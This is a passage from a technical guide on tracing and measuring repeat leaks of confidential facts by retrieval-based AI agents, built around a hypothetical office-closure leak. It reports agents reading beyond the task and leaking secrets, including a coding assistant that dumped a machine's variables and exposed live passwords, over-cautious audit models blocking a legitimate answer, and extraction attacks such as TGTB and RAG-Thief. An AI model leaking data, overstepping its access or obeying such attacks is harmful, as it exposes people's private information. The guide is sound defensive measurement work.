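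The tool results showed the agents 79.2% of the items. The agents disclosed at least one item in 46.8% of tasks, with rates ranging from 33.4% for GPT-5.4 to 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three language models decided by majority vote what counted as a disclosure, and no person checked their verdicts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Agents read an average of 5.1 records per task, and one run had 32 reads. In one example, the agent read a wiki page at the fourth step. It then tried an email identifier that no longer existed, searched again, read the right email at the seventh step and replied at the eighth. A trace of the last search would show only the email, but the wiki page was still in the agent's context when it replied, so any sentence in the reply could have come from that page.

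Logs need to cover search calls as well as the calls that open documents. Wang and Zhang note that some search tools return content along with the list of results. In Mattermost, one of the chat systems, a search returns whole messages, so an agent can pick up a secret without opening a record.

An instruction to respect privacy lowered the leak rate only from 46.8% to 43.0%. Wang and Zhang's audit method lowered it much further. After each round of reading, a second model lists the facts in the tool results and records the details of each that matter under contextual integrity, including its origin and recipient. Before the agent sends anything, the second model checks the draft against this list and approves it, returns it for vaguer wording or blocks it. The leak rate fell to 26.5% when the second model checked for details that identify people, 19.7% when it checked whether the task needed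 the fact, and 17.8% when it checked whether this recipient should have it.

The agents' helpfulness barely changed on average, though token use roughly doubled. Some failures came from too much caution. When a colleague asked in a public channel about a patient's appointment, the audit rejected two drafts, and the agent eventually sent a message that didn't answer the question.

An investigator can also use the audit's list as a record of where each fact came from when the agent read it. The list missed 29.5% of the protected items that the agents had read, however, so it can serve as an index to the raw tool results but can't replace them.

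Once the team knows the step, it can say what kind of mistake the agent made there. Baek and colleagues sort agent leaks into five kinds:

- **Data awareness:** the agent fails to recognise something sensitive in itself, such as a password.
- **Audience awareness:** it gives information to the wrong recipient or channel.
- **Policy compliance:** it breaks an explicit rule on handling data.
- **Data minimisation:** it retrieves, keeps or passes on more than the task needs.
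- **Access boundaries:** it uses tools or records outside the task.

The institutes ran three models on 12 routine tasks and judged every step. The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%, depending on the model, the set of tasks and which institute ran them. On a task that involved turning security findings into reports, the agents met at least 97% of the criteria for correct work, which would have satisfied a user checking the finished work, but only 10% of the runs were fully safe.

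The Leeds leak is mainly a failure of audience awareness. But the company had left the site open and the content unlabeled, so the agent had little information about who should see it. A taxonomy of agent mistakes doesn't cover those mistakes by the company.

### If a sub-agent had summarised HR-214

In the Leeds run, the answering model saw chunk 12. Suppose instead that the main agent had asked a sub-agent to find out about office changes. The sub-agent searches, reads HR-214 and MN-88, and replies: "Leeds support closes 28 Feb (41 staff). No other moves planned." The main agent answers the employee from this note, with no chunk of either document in its prompt.

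Limiting what the main agent can search would not have helped. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to a source can still receive its content through messages from agents earlier in the chain. In the runs El Yagoubi and colleagues examined, auditing only the final answers would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

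A shared run number groups the model calls but does not show which call fed which. The team would need these links:

| Link | What the trace must record | What the team cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to note | The note's identifier and its position in the main agent's prompt | See that the closure came from another agent |
| Note to its writer | The call that wrote the note and the call that requested it | Tell which of several sub-agents read HR-214 |
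| Writer to sources | The chunks in the sub-agent's prompt, with version, positions and hashes | Get from the note to the document |
| Search to permissions | The account under which the sub-agent searched | Tell whether the employee's access or a broader service account let the chunk through |

A sub-agent that searches under a service account may be able to read files that the employee can't. The leak would then come from the design of the system, even if the permissions on HR-214 were set correctly.

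The replays have to follow the same path. The team first replays the main agent's call with the Leeds sentence removed from the note, to check whether the note was the source. Then it replays the sub-agent's call without the two chunks, to check whether the sentence in the note came from those chunks.

Replaying the steps can also measure how often the content survives each one. Suppose the sub-agent mentions the closure in 6 of 10 notes, and the main agent repeats it in 9 of 10 answers when the note contains it and never otherwise. The chain then discloses the closure in about 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of runs. The 9 in 10 should come from replays on several notes, not only the one in the trace, because the sub-agent words its notes differently each time.

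The sub-agent might also save its note in shared memory. A week later, a colleague who asks about office moves could then get the sentence in a run with no search, and HR-214 would not appear in that run's trace. The memory entry needs to include the number of the run and call that wrote it, so that the team can trace the colleague's answer to the note, and the note to chunk 12.

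## Measuring whether similar prompts retrieve the same chunk

HR-214 and MN-88 are still in the index, and the next employee who asks about next quarter will word the question differently. The Leeds sentence can leak from them again only if that question retrieves one of the two chunks. This is fairly likely, because questions with similar meanings have similar embeddings and so tend to retrieve the same chunks. Similar questions don't always retrieve the same chunks, but the team can measure how often they do.

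### From similar queries to similar rankings

A little geometry shows how strong the link is. Suppose every embedding has length 1, so that the inner product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. Let q be the embedding of the employee's query and q′ that of a reworded one. The rewording changes the score of any chunk by at most the distance between the two:

d = √(2 − 2 × cos(q, q′))

If the queries are close, every chunk keeps roughly its old score, but its rank is less secure because it also depends on the other chunks' scores. Chunk 12 of HR-214 came second with a score of 0.81. Suppose the software puts the six best results in the prompt and the seventh scored 0.74, a margin of 0.07. In the worst case, a rewording lowers chunk 12's score by d and raises the seventh result's score by d. Chunk 12 is certain to stay in the prompt only if 2d is less than 0.07, which requires a cosine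 above 0.9994 between the two queries, and hardly any real rewording is that close.

The worst case is also rare, because the scores of chunks on the same subject tend to rise and fall together. A wording that lowers HR-214's score usually lowers its neighbours' scores too. Similar prompts therefore tend to retrieve the same chunk, but the geometry doesn't guarantee it.

*ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of a research agent that searched many times per question. Successive queries in a run had an average cosine similarity of 0.66, against 0.24 for queries from unrelated runs. Even so, 7.6 of the ten documents from the second search were new, though this fell to 3.9 from the eighth search onwards. An agent that keeps searching therefore retrieves many of the same documents again, which gives a chunk like HR-214's several chances to enter the prompt. An agent rewords its query to find something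 else, so an employee's paraphrase should usually stay closer to the original.

### Comparing two lists of results

Researchers compare result lists with a few standard measures. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The overlap coefficient, as used below, is the fraction of the old list that is still in the new one. Neither measure depends on rank.

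Rank-biased overlap (RBO) does. *Assessing top-$k$ preferences* (2020) defines it as a weighted average of the agreement at each depth, where the agreement at depth 3, for example, is the number of items that the two top threes share, divided by three. The weights shrink by a constant factor p at each step down the list:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(i−1) × (agreement at depth i)

With p = 0.9, a common choice, the measure models a reader who looks at ten results on average. The table compares a list of five results with the lists from two reworded searches. Because the lists are short, the weights of the five depths are rescaled to add up to 1.

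| Search | Results, best first | Jaccard | Overlap | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A, B, C, D, E | | | |
| Rewording 1 | A, B, C, F, G | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Rewording 2 | F, G, A, B, C | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.25 |

Both rewordings keep A, B and C, but the second pushes them down the list, and only RBO registers the difference.

If the leaked sentence is in chunk D, neither rewording retrieves it, not even the one that scores 0.89. If it is in chunk A, both rewordings retrieve it, including the one that scores 0.25. These measures describe how steady a search is in general, so for a leak the team also has to check each list for the chunk that contains the leaked sentence.

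### When the question stays the same

*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang and Tallent, 2025) presents ReproRAG, a set of tests for whether repeating a search gives the same results. Wang and Tallent ran each query five times against several kinds of index, on CPUs, on GPUs and across four machines. With the documents, embeddings and random seeds fixed, each query returned an identical list of results every time. This was true even for approximate indexes, which save time by not comparing the query with every chunk and which people often blame for unstable results.

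To test how retrieval changes as a company adds documents, Wang and Tallent ran 100 queries on an index of about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more and ran the queries again. On average, about 80% of each query's original top 50 documents remained. With one type of index, the share ranged from 64% to 92% across queries. The documents that remained stayed in exactly the same order.

Both results are close to what we would expect. A document's score depends only on the query and the document, so new documents can rank between old ones but can't change the old ones' order. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so if they resembled the old ones, they should have taken about a fifth of the places in the results.

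On the same assumption, the chunks lost are mostly those at the bottom of the list. An average of 0.5 new chunks would rank above a chunk in second place, and the chance of five or more, enough to push it out of a six-chunk prompt, is about 0.2%. HR-214 is unlikely to drop out of the results just because the company keeps writing documents. A batch of twenty memos about next quarter's deadlines could push it out, since all of them would compete for the same places.

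Changing the embedding model has a much larger effect. Wang and Tallent compared three models on 5,000 documents. Any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results, and they ranked the shared documents in quite different orders. Changing the search method also changes the results. In *SciRet* (2026), a study of search in scientific papers, the top tens from embedding search and keyword search had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.213, which is between three and four shared documents out of ten. A retrieval rate measured on one search set-up is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another.

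An agent's results also vary more than those of the search tool it uses, because the agent may write different queries each time. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked web-searching assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic which products to buy, repeating each of 50 prompts 30 times within a day. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.50 to 0.61 for the lists of recommended brands and 0.40 to 0.74 for the retrieved websites, depending on the model and its settings.

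Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, found far less agreement when they gave Google's Deep Research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. Each report cited about 79 web addresses, and a typical pair of reports had only one or two in common. The experiment used a single prompt on the open web, where thousands of pages cover the same topic, and it is unclear how much of the variation came from the search and how much from the writing. The reports agreed more on names from small categories, such as states and known hacker groups, than on names from large ones, such as security products. A company probably has only a handful of documents about office closures, so its agent should return to the same ones more often than a web agent does.

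### When the wording changes

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, gives the most direct evidence on how rewording a question affects which chunks are retrieved. The researchers took questions from six public collections, had a model paraphrase them, and retrieved the top five Wikipedia chunks for each wording. For each question, they compared the chunks retrieved for five paraphrases, pair by pair.

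| Question collection | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| ELI5 (open-ended explanations) | 27.1% |
| TriviaQA | 32.5% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% |

With five chunks per list, an average similarity of 27.1% means that two paraphrases shared about two chunks, and 52.4% means that they shared between three and four. Similarity varied widely between questions. On Natural Questions, 31% of the questions scored below 0.2, while 24% scored 0.5 or more.

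These figures may make a leak look less repeatable than it is. On TriviaQA, two paraphrases shared only about a third of their chunks, yet a small model answered 56% of the original questions exactly right and 55% of the paraphrased ones. Some of those answers must have come from the model's training. For the rest, a likely reason is that the passage with the answer stays near the top of the results while the weaker matches below it change, or that another passage contains the same fact.

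The product study gives a rougher picture of whole assistants. When Jack and colleagues made cosmetic changes to prompts, such as writing "top" for "best" or recasting a question as a request, the similarity of the recommendations was 0.29, compared with 0.50–0.61 for identical prompts. When they added a constraint, such as a country or a type of company, it fell to 0.14. Setting the models to reason for longer changed the similarity by no more than 0.05. The researchers all work for Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how AI assistants present brands, and their paper argues against a kind of tracking tool that other firms sell. They also compared brands rather than chunks, and a question with many reasonable answers leaves more room for variation than a question about one document.

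Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2017), in *Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations*, used 100 topics, each with 19 to 101 different human-written queries. They merged each topic's results into one ranking and used rank-biased overlap (RBO) to measure how close each query's results came to it. The average RBO was below 0.25 for about a quarter of the topics and above 0.5 for about 12%. Topics with more wordings were only slightly less consistent, so the team can't predict how stable the Leeds topic is from the number of ways to ask about it.

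The effect of a change in wording depends on the type of change and the length of the query. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the quality of the top ten results from eight embedding models falls when queries are altered. On MS MARCO, whose queries average six words, replacing one word with a synonym lowered quality by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing lowered it by 13% to 20%. On HotpotQA, whose questions average almost 18 words, paraphrasing lowered it by only about 3%. When one word in a longer question changes, more of the other words are left to match the right text. The employee's question had seven words and the agent's rewritten query had six, so the Leeds search is among the more sensitive ones.

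Adding keyword search to embedding search does not reliably make the results less sensitive to rewording. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) compares the ranking quality of several search methods under three styles of rewording. When the queries became conversational, ranking quality fell 11.6% for embedding search and 7.9% for a mixture of embedding search and a learned form of keyword search. When they became half-technical, it fell 9.9% for embedding search and 13.6% for the mixture.

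All of this evidence comes from public collections. *RARE* (2026), a test on legal, financial and patent texts full of near-duplicates, comes closest to a company's files. Its results suggest that similar passages make the right one harder to find, while passages that repeat the same information give the search other routes to it. Other redundancy plans with the same template may therefore crowd chunk 12 out of the results, but MN-88 gives the search another route to the Leeds sentence.

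### What moves a chunk in or out of the prompt

Chunks that say the same thing are not equally likely to be retrieved. According to *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026), embedding search ranks a passage higher if it is short, uses the query's own words, puts the relevant information near the beginning, or repeats the important names. In HR-214, the Leeds sentence starts about a third of the way into its chunk. If the meeting notes are brief and open with office news, some wordings of the query could rank MN-88 above the document it was copied from.

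The employee never mentioned offices, but the agent's rewritten query did, and that probably helped to bring up the personnel file. Query rewriting can make results vary less than the employees' wording if the agent turns many different questions into much the same query, or more if it rewrites the same question differently each time. The effect also depends on the search method. According to *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026), rewriting by a language model changed the quality of results less under embedding search than under keyword search, where every added word can create a new match.

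After the search, reranking and trimming affect which chunks reach the model. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 500 questions. With two results per search (k = 2), the search found the right source for 72.6% of the questions, but the answer was in the prompt for only 69.9%. With five results, the figures were 83.4% and 79.6%. Part of the gap arises because the last chunks don't fit within the prompt's size limit. Raising k is a common way to improve answers, but it also raises the chance that a sensitive chunk enters the prompt. Reranking made little difference in this test, probably because the reranker used nearly the same similarity signal as the search. A reranker that reads the question and the chunk together could change the order much more.

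Permission filters determine which chunks can be retrieved. If a filter excludes HR-214 for support staff, HR-214's retrieval rate for them is zero, whatever they ask. When both a personnel manager and the support employee can access chunk 12, the manager may be less likely to get it if they can also open hundreds of planning files, because more chunks compete for the six places.

### Building a paraphrase set

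To estimate the risk for the Leeds sentence, the team needs a paraphrase set, a list of differently worded prompts that ask for the same thing. Real questions from the company's traces are the best starting point, since they show how employees write. A model or a few colleagues can then add more by making the kinds of changes that researchers have tested: synonyms, a new sentence structure, dropped small words, typing errors, an added place or team, and a broader or narrower request.

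Paraphrases written by a model tend to drift from the original meaning. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, a question about someone's nationality became one about ethnic background. On one collection, 37.0% of answers to the original questions were exactly correct, compared with 27.4% for the paraphrases. When the researchers gave the paraphrasing model the correct answer to keep it on the subject, the share was 36.4%.

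That remedy would spoil a leak test, because a model that has seen the Leeds sentence may write prompts about Leeds or closures, which an employee who knows nothing of the plan would not type. The team should give the paraphrasing model only the original question, and someone should read the paraphrases it writes.

Prompts that drift are still useful if the team labels them. An employee who asks about booking leave in February isn't asking for a quarterly plan, but the search may bring up HR-214 anyway, and a leak in that case would be just as serious. Close paraphrases alone can't show how far the risk extends, so the team writes ten prompts of each of four kinds.

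| Kind of prompt | Example | Prompts | HR-214 or MN-88 in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes of wording | What should I prepare for next quarter? | 10 | 9 |
| New structure | Give me a to-do list for the coming quarter | 10 | 8 |
| Added detail | What should the York support team plan for next quarter? | 10 | 6 |
| Loosely related | Can I book leave at the end of February? | 10 | 3 |
| All | | 40 | 26 |

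The team runs each prompt through the whole system, including the rewriting, filters and trimming, using a test account with the same group memberships as the employee and with the answer cache off. It then checks the prompt of every model call in the run for the chunk. If the agent's rewriting varies, running a prompt once is a noisy test of that prompt. But for a fixed number of runs, forty prompts run once each give a better estimate of the overall rate than ten prompts run four times each, because repeating a prompt doesn't show how other wordings behave.

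### The retrieval rate

The retrieval rate is the share of similar prompts for which the source, or a copy of it, ends up in the model's context. For the Leeds sentence it is 26/40, or 0.65. The 26 are all the runs in which the closure was in the model's context, whether or not the answer disclosed it.

The retrieval rate has to count runs that retrieved either copy. HR-214 was in the prompt in 21 runs, MN-88 in 17, and both in 12. Counting only HR-214 would have given a rate of 0.53 and missed the five runs in which the meeting notes alone supplied the sentence.

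The rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Search researchers have a related measure, retrievability, which Azzopardi and Vinay introduced in 2008 and *Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems Using Structural Equation Modelling* (2018) describes. It adds up a document's results over many queries and weights each query by how likely people are to use it. Applied to a leak, it becomes:

retrieval rate = Σ L(q) × f(q)

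Here L(q) is the share of real prompts that prompt q stands for, and f(q) is 1 if the source reached the model's prompt and 0 if it didn't. The 0.65 figure gives all forty prompts equal weight. Suppose the traces show that employees' questions in this area are 10% small changes, 20% new structures, 30% added detail and 40% loosely related. The weighted rate is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.55.

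Weighting each wording by how often employees use it can also raise the estimated retrieval rate. Bailey and colleagues found that the most popular query for a topic retrieved relevant pages better than the average query did, with scores of 0.474 and 0.405 on one measure. If the leaked chunk is a good match for a common question, counting each distinct wording once will understate how often employees retrieve it.

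Forty prompts give only a rough estimate. If they were a random sample of what employees ask, 26 hits would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.50 and 0.78. The team should keep the prompts and rerun them whenever the company changes the embedding model or imports a large batch of documents.

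## Estimating how often the source will leak again

At least one copy of the Leeds sentence reached the prompt for 26 of the team's 40 reworded questions. The agent won't repeat it every time. An employee who asks about booking leave may get a plain answer about leave, even though HR-214 is in the prompt. The team therefore needs a second number, the disclosure rate, which is the share of runs that reveal the closure when a copy is in the prompt. Multiplying the two gives the share of similar prompts that will leak again:

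recurrence rate = retrieval rate × disclosure rate

The formula assumes that the fact can reach the answer only through the source. Without that assumption there is a second term:

recurrence rate = r × d + (1 − r) × d₀

Here r is the retrieval rate, d is the disclosure rate, and d₀ is how often the agent states the fact when no copy is in the prompt. None of the ten replays without the two chunks mentioned Leeds, and the date check makes the model's weights an unlikely source, so the team sets d₀ to zero.

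The team could also run the forty prompts and count the leaks, but it would probably see only about five and wouldn't learn whether the search or the model contributed more. If it measures the two rates separately, it mainly needs to remeasure r after changing the embedding model and d after changing the answering model.

### Evidence from extraction attacks

The best evidence that the two factors can be measured separately comes from the LeakDojo experiments of Zhang and colleagues. They ran six published methods for extracting documents against four document collections and fourteen language models, with 200 queries per attack. Each method has one part that chooses what to search for and another that tries to make the model repeat what the search found. They measured three things:

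- **Coverage:** the number of distinct chunks retrieved, divided by the most that the queries could have retrieved.
- **Trigger rate:** the share of queries whose answer reproduced at least one retrieved chunk.
- **Total leakage:** the number of distinct chunks leaked, divided by the same maximum as for coverage.

Total leakage was close to coverage times trigger rate. The table shows this for two of the methods, TGTB and RAG-Thief, on the Enron emails.

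| Method and model | Coverage | Trigger rate | Product | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB, Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| TGTB, Qwen3-235B | 87.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| RAG-Thief, Gemini 3 Flash | 69.4% | 61.0% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| RAG-Thief, Qwen3-235B | 66.0% | 98.5% | 65.0% | 65.3% |

They also paired each method's search part with every other method's instruction part, using one collection and one small model. The product was usually close to the measured leakage.

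The product sometimes predicts leakage poorly. For one method on a financial collection with DeepSeek-V3, it predicts 43.9%, but the measured leakage was 22.9%. This is probably because the trigger rate counts a query as soon as one chunk leaks, while the product treats every chunk retrieved by that query as leaked. The Leeds team avoids this problem because it tracks a single fact.

These percentages don't carry over to an office. The attacks were hostile and designed to extract whole chunks, whereas the employee in the Leeds case asked an ordinary question. Coverage also doesn't measure the chance of retrieving any particular email. With five chunks per query, 200 queries can retrieve at most 1,000 distinct chunks, so 87% coverage means about 870 emails out of 577,401. If all 200 queries had returned the same five emails, coverage would have been 0.5%, yet each of those emails would have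 had a retrieval rate of 100%. A company with one sensitive file should worry about that file's retrieval rate, because the file could be retrieved repeatedly even when coverage is low.

### How much depends on the answering model

TGTB triggered disclosure in 88.5% of queries to Gemini 3 Flash and 0.5% of queries to Qwen3-235B. It retrieved almost the same share of the Enron emails with both models, so nearly all of the difference in leakage came from the answering model.

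On the same emails, RAG-Thief triggered disclosure in 98.5% of queries to Qwen3-235B but only 4.0% of queries to GPT-5.1. The disclosure rate depends on the combination of model and request, so the team can't rely on a single figure for its model.

Zhang and colleagues found that models that are better at following instructions leaked more. Trigger rate correlated with the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following (r = 0.578, p = 0.039). This correlation accounts for about a third of the variation between models. The pattern is unsurprising when the instruction comes from an attacker. But when the question is innocent, a model that follows instructions well might also follow the company's confidentiality rules, so the effect could weaken or reverse.

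The link between leakage and faithfulness is more worrying for an ordinary company, because most buyers of a RAG system want faithful answers, meaning ones whose statements the retrieved text supports. On three collections, the more faithful set-ups also leaked more. Summarising the chunks before the model saw them cut leakage substantially but made the answers less faithful. A company that switches to a model that stays closer to the retrieved text may therefore leak more often without changing any permissions.

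The leak rate also depends on the software that runs the model. In Guo and colleagues' workspace tasks, where nobody tried to extract information, Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw, another agent framework. All 12 agents completed at least 93.8% of the tasks, so an agent's completion rate is a poor guide to how often it leaks. The Leeds team has to measure the disclosure rate with the company's own agent, including its standing instructions and logged settings.

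### Replaying the paraphrases

The team replays ten times the logged prompt from each of the 26 runs where it contained a copy, for 260 replays. If an agent made several model calls, the replay starts at the first call that contained a copy, because the closure might reach the answer through a summary. The team counts a run as a disclosure if it reveals the closure in any wording, even without the date or the number of staff.

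Runs that end without an answer shouldn't automatically count as safe. When Baek and colleagues tested agents at the Singapore and Korean institutes, they marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked something. This applied to 19.1% of the criteria in one set of runs, and counting those as safe would have overstated the safety of an agent that had simply failed. In the Leeds replays, an agent might stop after trying to call a disconnected tool. The team should rerun such cases, not record them as clean.

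| Kind of prompt | Prompts with a copy | Runs that disclosed | Disclosure rate | Recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes of wording | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| New structure | 8 of 10 | 16 of 80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Added detail | 6 of 10 | 8 of 60 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Loosely related | 3 of 10 | 1 of 30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All | 26 of 40 | 52 of 260 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The recurrence rate is 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13, or roughly one leak for every eight similar questions.

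In this example, the prompts that are most likely to retrieve the source are also the most likely to disclose it. This is plausible, because a question about planning gives the model a reason to mention a closure and a question about leave does not. It also means that the team has to multiply the two rates within each kind of prompt before averaging. With the same weights as for the retrieval rate, the recurrence rate is:

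0.1 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.087

Multiplying the weighted retrieval rate, 0.55, by the overall disclosure rate of 0.20 would give 0.11, which is about a quarter too high.

The team can multiply the rate by the number of questions to estimate the number of leaks, which is easier to act on. If employees ask 200 questions of this kind each month, a rate of 0.087 means about 17 leaks a month until the company announces the closure or deals with the source.

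### Why the original prompt overstates the risk

The agent disclosed the closure in eight of ten replays of the original prompt. Because the replays were new runs, 80% is a fair estimate of the leak rate for that prompt. If the same rate applied to every similar question, ten questions would almost certainly produce a leak. But the rate for similar questions is probably lower, since the team is studying this prompt only because it leaked, and a security team is more likely to notice prompts that leak often.

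The paraphrases show how strong this effect can be. Nine of them account for all 52 disclosures, with 10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1 disclosures in ten replays. The other 17 never disclosed the closure, and the remaining 14 of the 40 prompts never retrieved a copy. Suppose employees send all forty prompts equally often and one of them leaks. The chance that a given prompt was responsible is proportional to its leak rate p, so the average leak rate of the prompt behind a complaint is:

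Σp² / Σp = 3.70 / 5.20 ≈ 0.71

If a set of prompts leaks 13% of the time on average, the prompts that people complain about will therefore tend to leak around 70% of the time, so an 80% rate for the employee's question is not surprising.

Published benchmarks can have the same bias. Guo and colleagues had a model rewrite their task instructions to make unnecessary disclosure more likely, though the instructions did not ask for protected information. They then ran each task on one agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, and kept only the tasks on which it leaked. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, and the resulting rates are useful for comparing agents, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office task leaks.

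### How uncertain the estimate is

The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a proportion. For a proportion p measured in n runs, the 95% interval is:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 52 disclosures in 260 runs, the formula gives a range of 0.16 to 0.25. Multiplying both ends by the retrieval rate of 0.65 suggests a recurrence rate between 0.10 and 0.16. This range is much too narrow because the formula treats the 260 runs as independent, but they come from only 26 prompts. Ten replays of a prompt that always leaks produce ten disclosures but provide very little information about other wordings.

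When Baek and colleagues tested agents, runs of the same task clustered in the same way. In the Singapore institute's runs of its own six tasks, one model was fully safe in 31 of 60 runs, but in none of the ten runs on a task about a customer's delayed delivery. Testing only that task would have suggested that the model was never fully safe, and omitting it would have overstated the model's safety.

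A simple correction is to give each of the forty prompts a single number, the share of its runs that leaked, with zero for the 14 that never retrieved a copy. The average is still 0.13. The standard deviation of the forty numbers is 0.28, so the standard error is 0.28/√40, or 0.044, and the 95% interval for the recurrence rate is about 0.04 to 0.22. This interval is rough because most of the numbers are zero. A bootstrap would handle the lopsided data better. It repeatedly draws forty prompts at random from the original forty, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average each time.

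Running each prompt a hundred times instead of ten would shrink the standard error by less than 3%, while doubling the number of prompts would shrink it by about 29%. So the team should next write more prompts, preferably based on real questions.

Guo and colleagues' intervals probably have a milder form of this problem. They calculated a range of 29.6% to 35.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code by treating 936 tasks as separate observations, but the tasks come from 212 scenarios, and several of them share the same people and records.

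### Ten people asking, or one person asking ten times

The chance of at least one leak in n independent prompts is 1 − (1 − recurrence rate)ⁿ. For ten similar prompts at a recurrence rate of 0.13, that is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 0.75. Over the range from 0.04 to 0.22, the chance could be anywhere from about a third to nine in ten.

"Independent" here means that ten employees each word the question in their own way. If one employee sends the same question ten times and gets the same search results each time, all ten attempts have the same leak rate. The chance of at least one leak, averaged over the forty prompts in the set, is then only about 0.22, because 31 of them never leaked. The expected number of leaks is 1.3 in both cases, but the employee who repeats the question sees the closure either several times or never.

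Leaks were concentrated in the same tasks when Guo and colleagues ran every task five times. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks on the first run and in 46.0% on at least one of the five runs. If every task had a 32.5% chance of leaking on each run, about 86% would have leaked at least once. Most tasks evidently had either a high or a low chance of leaking on every run.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found something similar within long exchanges between agents, with an adversary watching. In one group of channels, 970 runs produced 311 first-time disclosures of protected values. Of these, 188 came in the second and third turns (94 per turn), and only 69 came in the last ten of the 20 turns (about seven per turn). A conversation that hasn't leaked early on is therefore less likely to leak later than a constant rate would suggest.

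New tasks seem to keep adding risk. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a test of agents with memory in which the share of a user's personal details that a small model had wrongly disclosed at least once grew with each batch of tasks, reaching about 26% after 48 tasks. Each task was a new context in which a detail might be out of place. For the Leeds sentence, the number of different people asking different questions is therefore a better guide to the risk than the total number of queries.

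Employees' real questions will fall somewhere in between. If a manager circulates a suggested question for quarterly planning, most of the department will paste in the same words, and news of the closure may reach nearly all of them or none.

### A coding assistant that leaked across ten sessions

*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a real case of repeated leaks on 22 November. An AI coding assistant exposed production passwords and HR tokens (keys that let software log in) after reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. In a routine code review, an assistant that couldn't find its configuration file read all of the computer's variables instead and exposed live passwords. The findings came from NordLayer AI Scout, and NordLayer has a commercial interest in publicising such cases because it sells network security to businesses.

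A coding agent that reads the same file in every session has a retrieval rate close to 1. The file isn't ranked against others, so it can't drop out of the results, and rewording the request makes little difference if the agent opens the whole file anyway. The recurrence rate therefore nearly equals the disclosure rate. The Leeds sentence is safer in this respect, because about a third of the paraphrases never retrieved it.

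Udinmwen also points out that such agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. If an agent starts each session without a record of the last one, a warning in one session doesn't lower the leak rate in the next. In the Leeds case, if the employee replied that the agent shouldn't have mentioned the closure, that might change the rest of the conversation, but the next employee would start with the same prompt and the same chance of a leak.

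Ten sessions show that the problem recurs, but estimating its rate would also require the number of sessions in which the assistant read such files without exposing anything. The ten sessions involve only one agent, so they are weak evidence about coding assistants in general. The confession in the headline also needs to be checked against a log of what the assistant read and sent.

### If the text was memorised or invented

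The recurrence formula applies to leaks the team has traced to a source in the index. If the fact came from the model's weights, or the model made it up, the chance of seeing it again depends on other factors.

| Origin of the statement | What replays usually show | Who can receive it | What determines recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced source | It disappears when the team removes every copy from the prompt | Anyone whose searches can reach a copy | Retrieval rate times disclosure rate |
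| Memorised text | It appears without any retrieved text | Anyone who uses that model | How readily a prompt draws it out |
| Invented statement | Its details change from run to run | Anyone who asks a question that invites a guess | How often the model guesses, and how much its guesses vary |

A model can leak memorised text without retrieving anything, so file permissions have no effect. The leaked fact can appear for users in other departments or, if the supplier trained on it, in other companies. The team can measure the recurrence rate, d₀ in the longer formula, by running the paraphrase set without retrieved text. That rate may be higher than the one employees see, since Khaderi and colleagues found that adding retrieved passages suppressed memorised text. It applies to only one version of the model, so the team would have to measure it again after each update.

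A statement the model invents isn't a leak, because the information didn't come from any source, although an employee reading it can't tell the difference. Suppose the company had no plan to close the Leeds office and the model made up the whole sentence. It would rarely invent the same date and staff number for differently worded questions. The team would probably see 31 March and 25 staff in one run, and the end of the quarter with no number in the next. The rate for that exact sentence would be close to zero, but the rate for invented closures in general could be high.

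The number of staff is better evidence than the date. Companies often close offices at the end of a month, so a model could guess 28 February by luck, but 41 is hard to guess. The team should compare answers across the paraphrases, because a model given the same prompt repeatedly at a low temperature may choose the same invented words each time.

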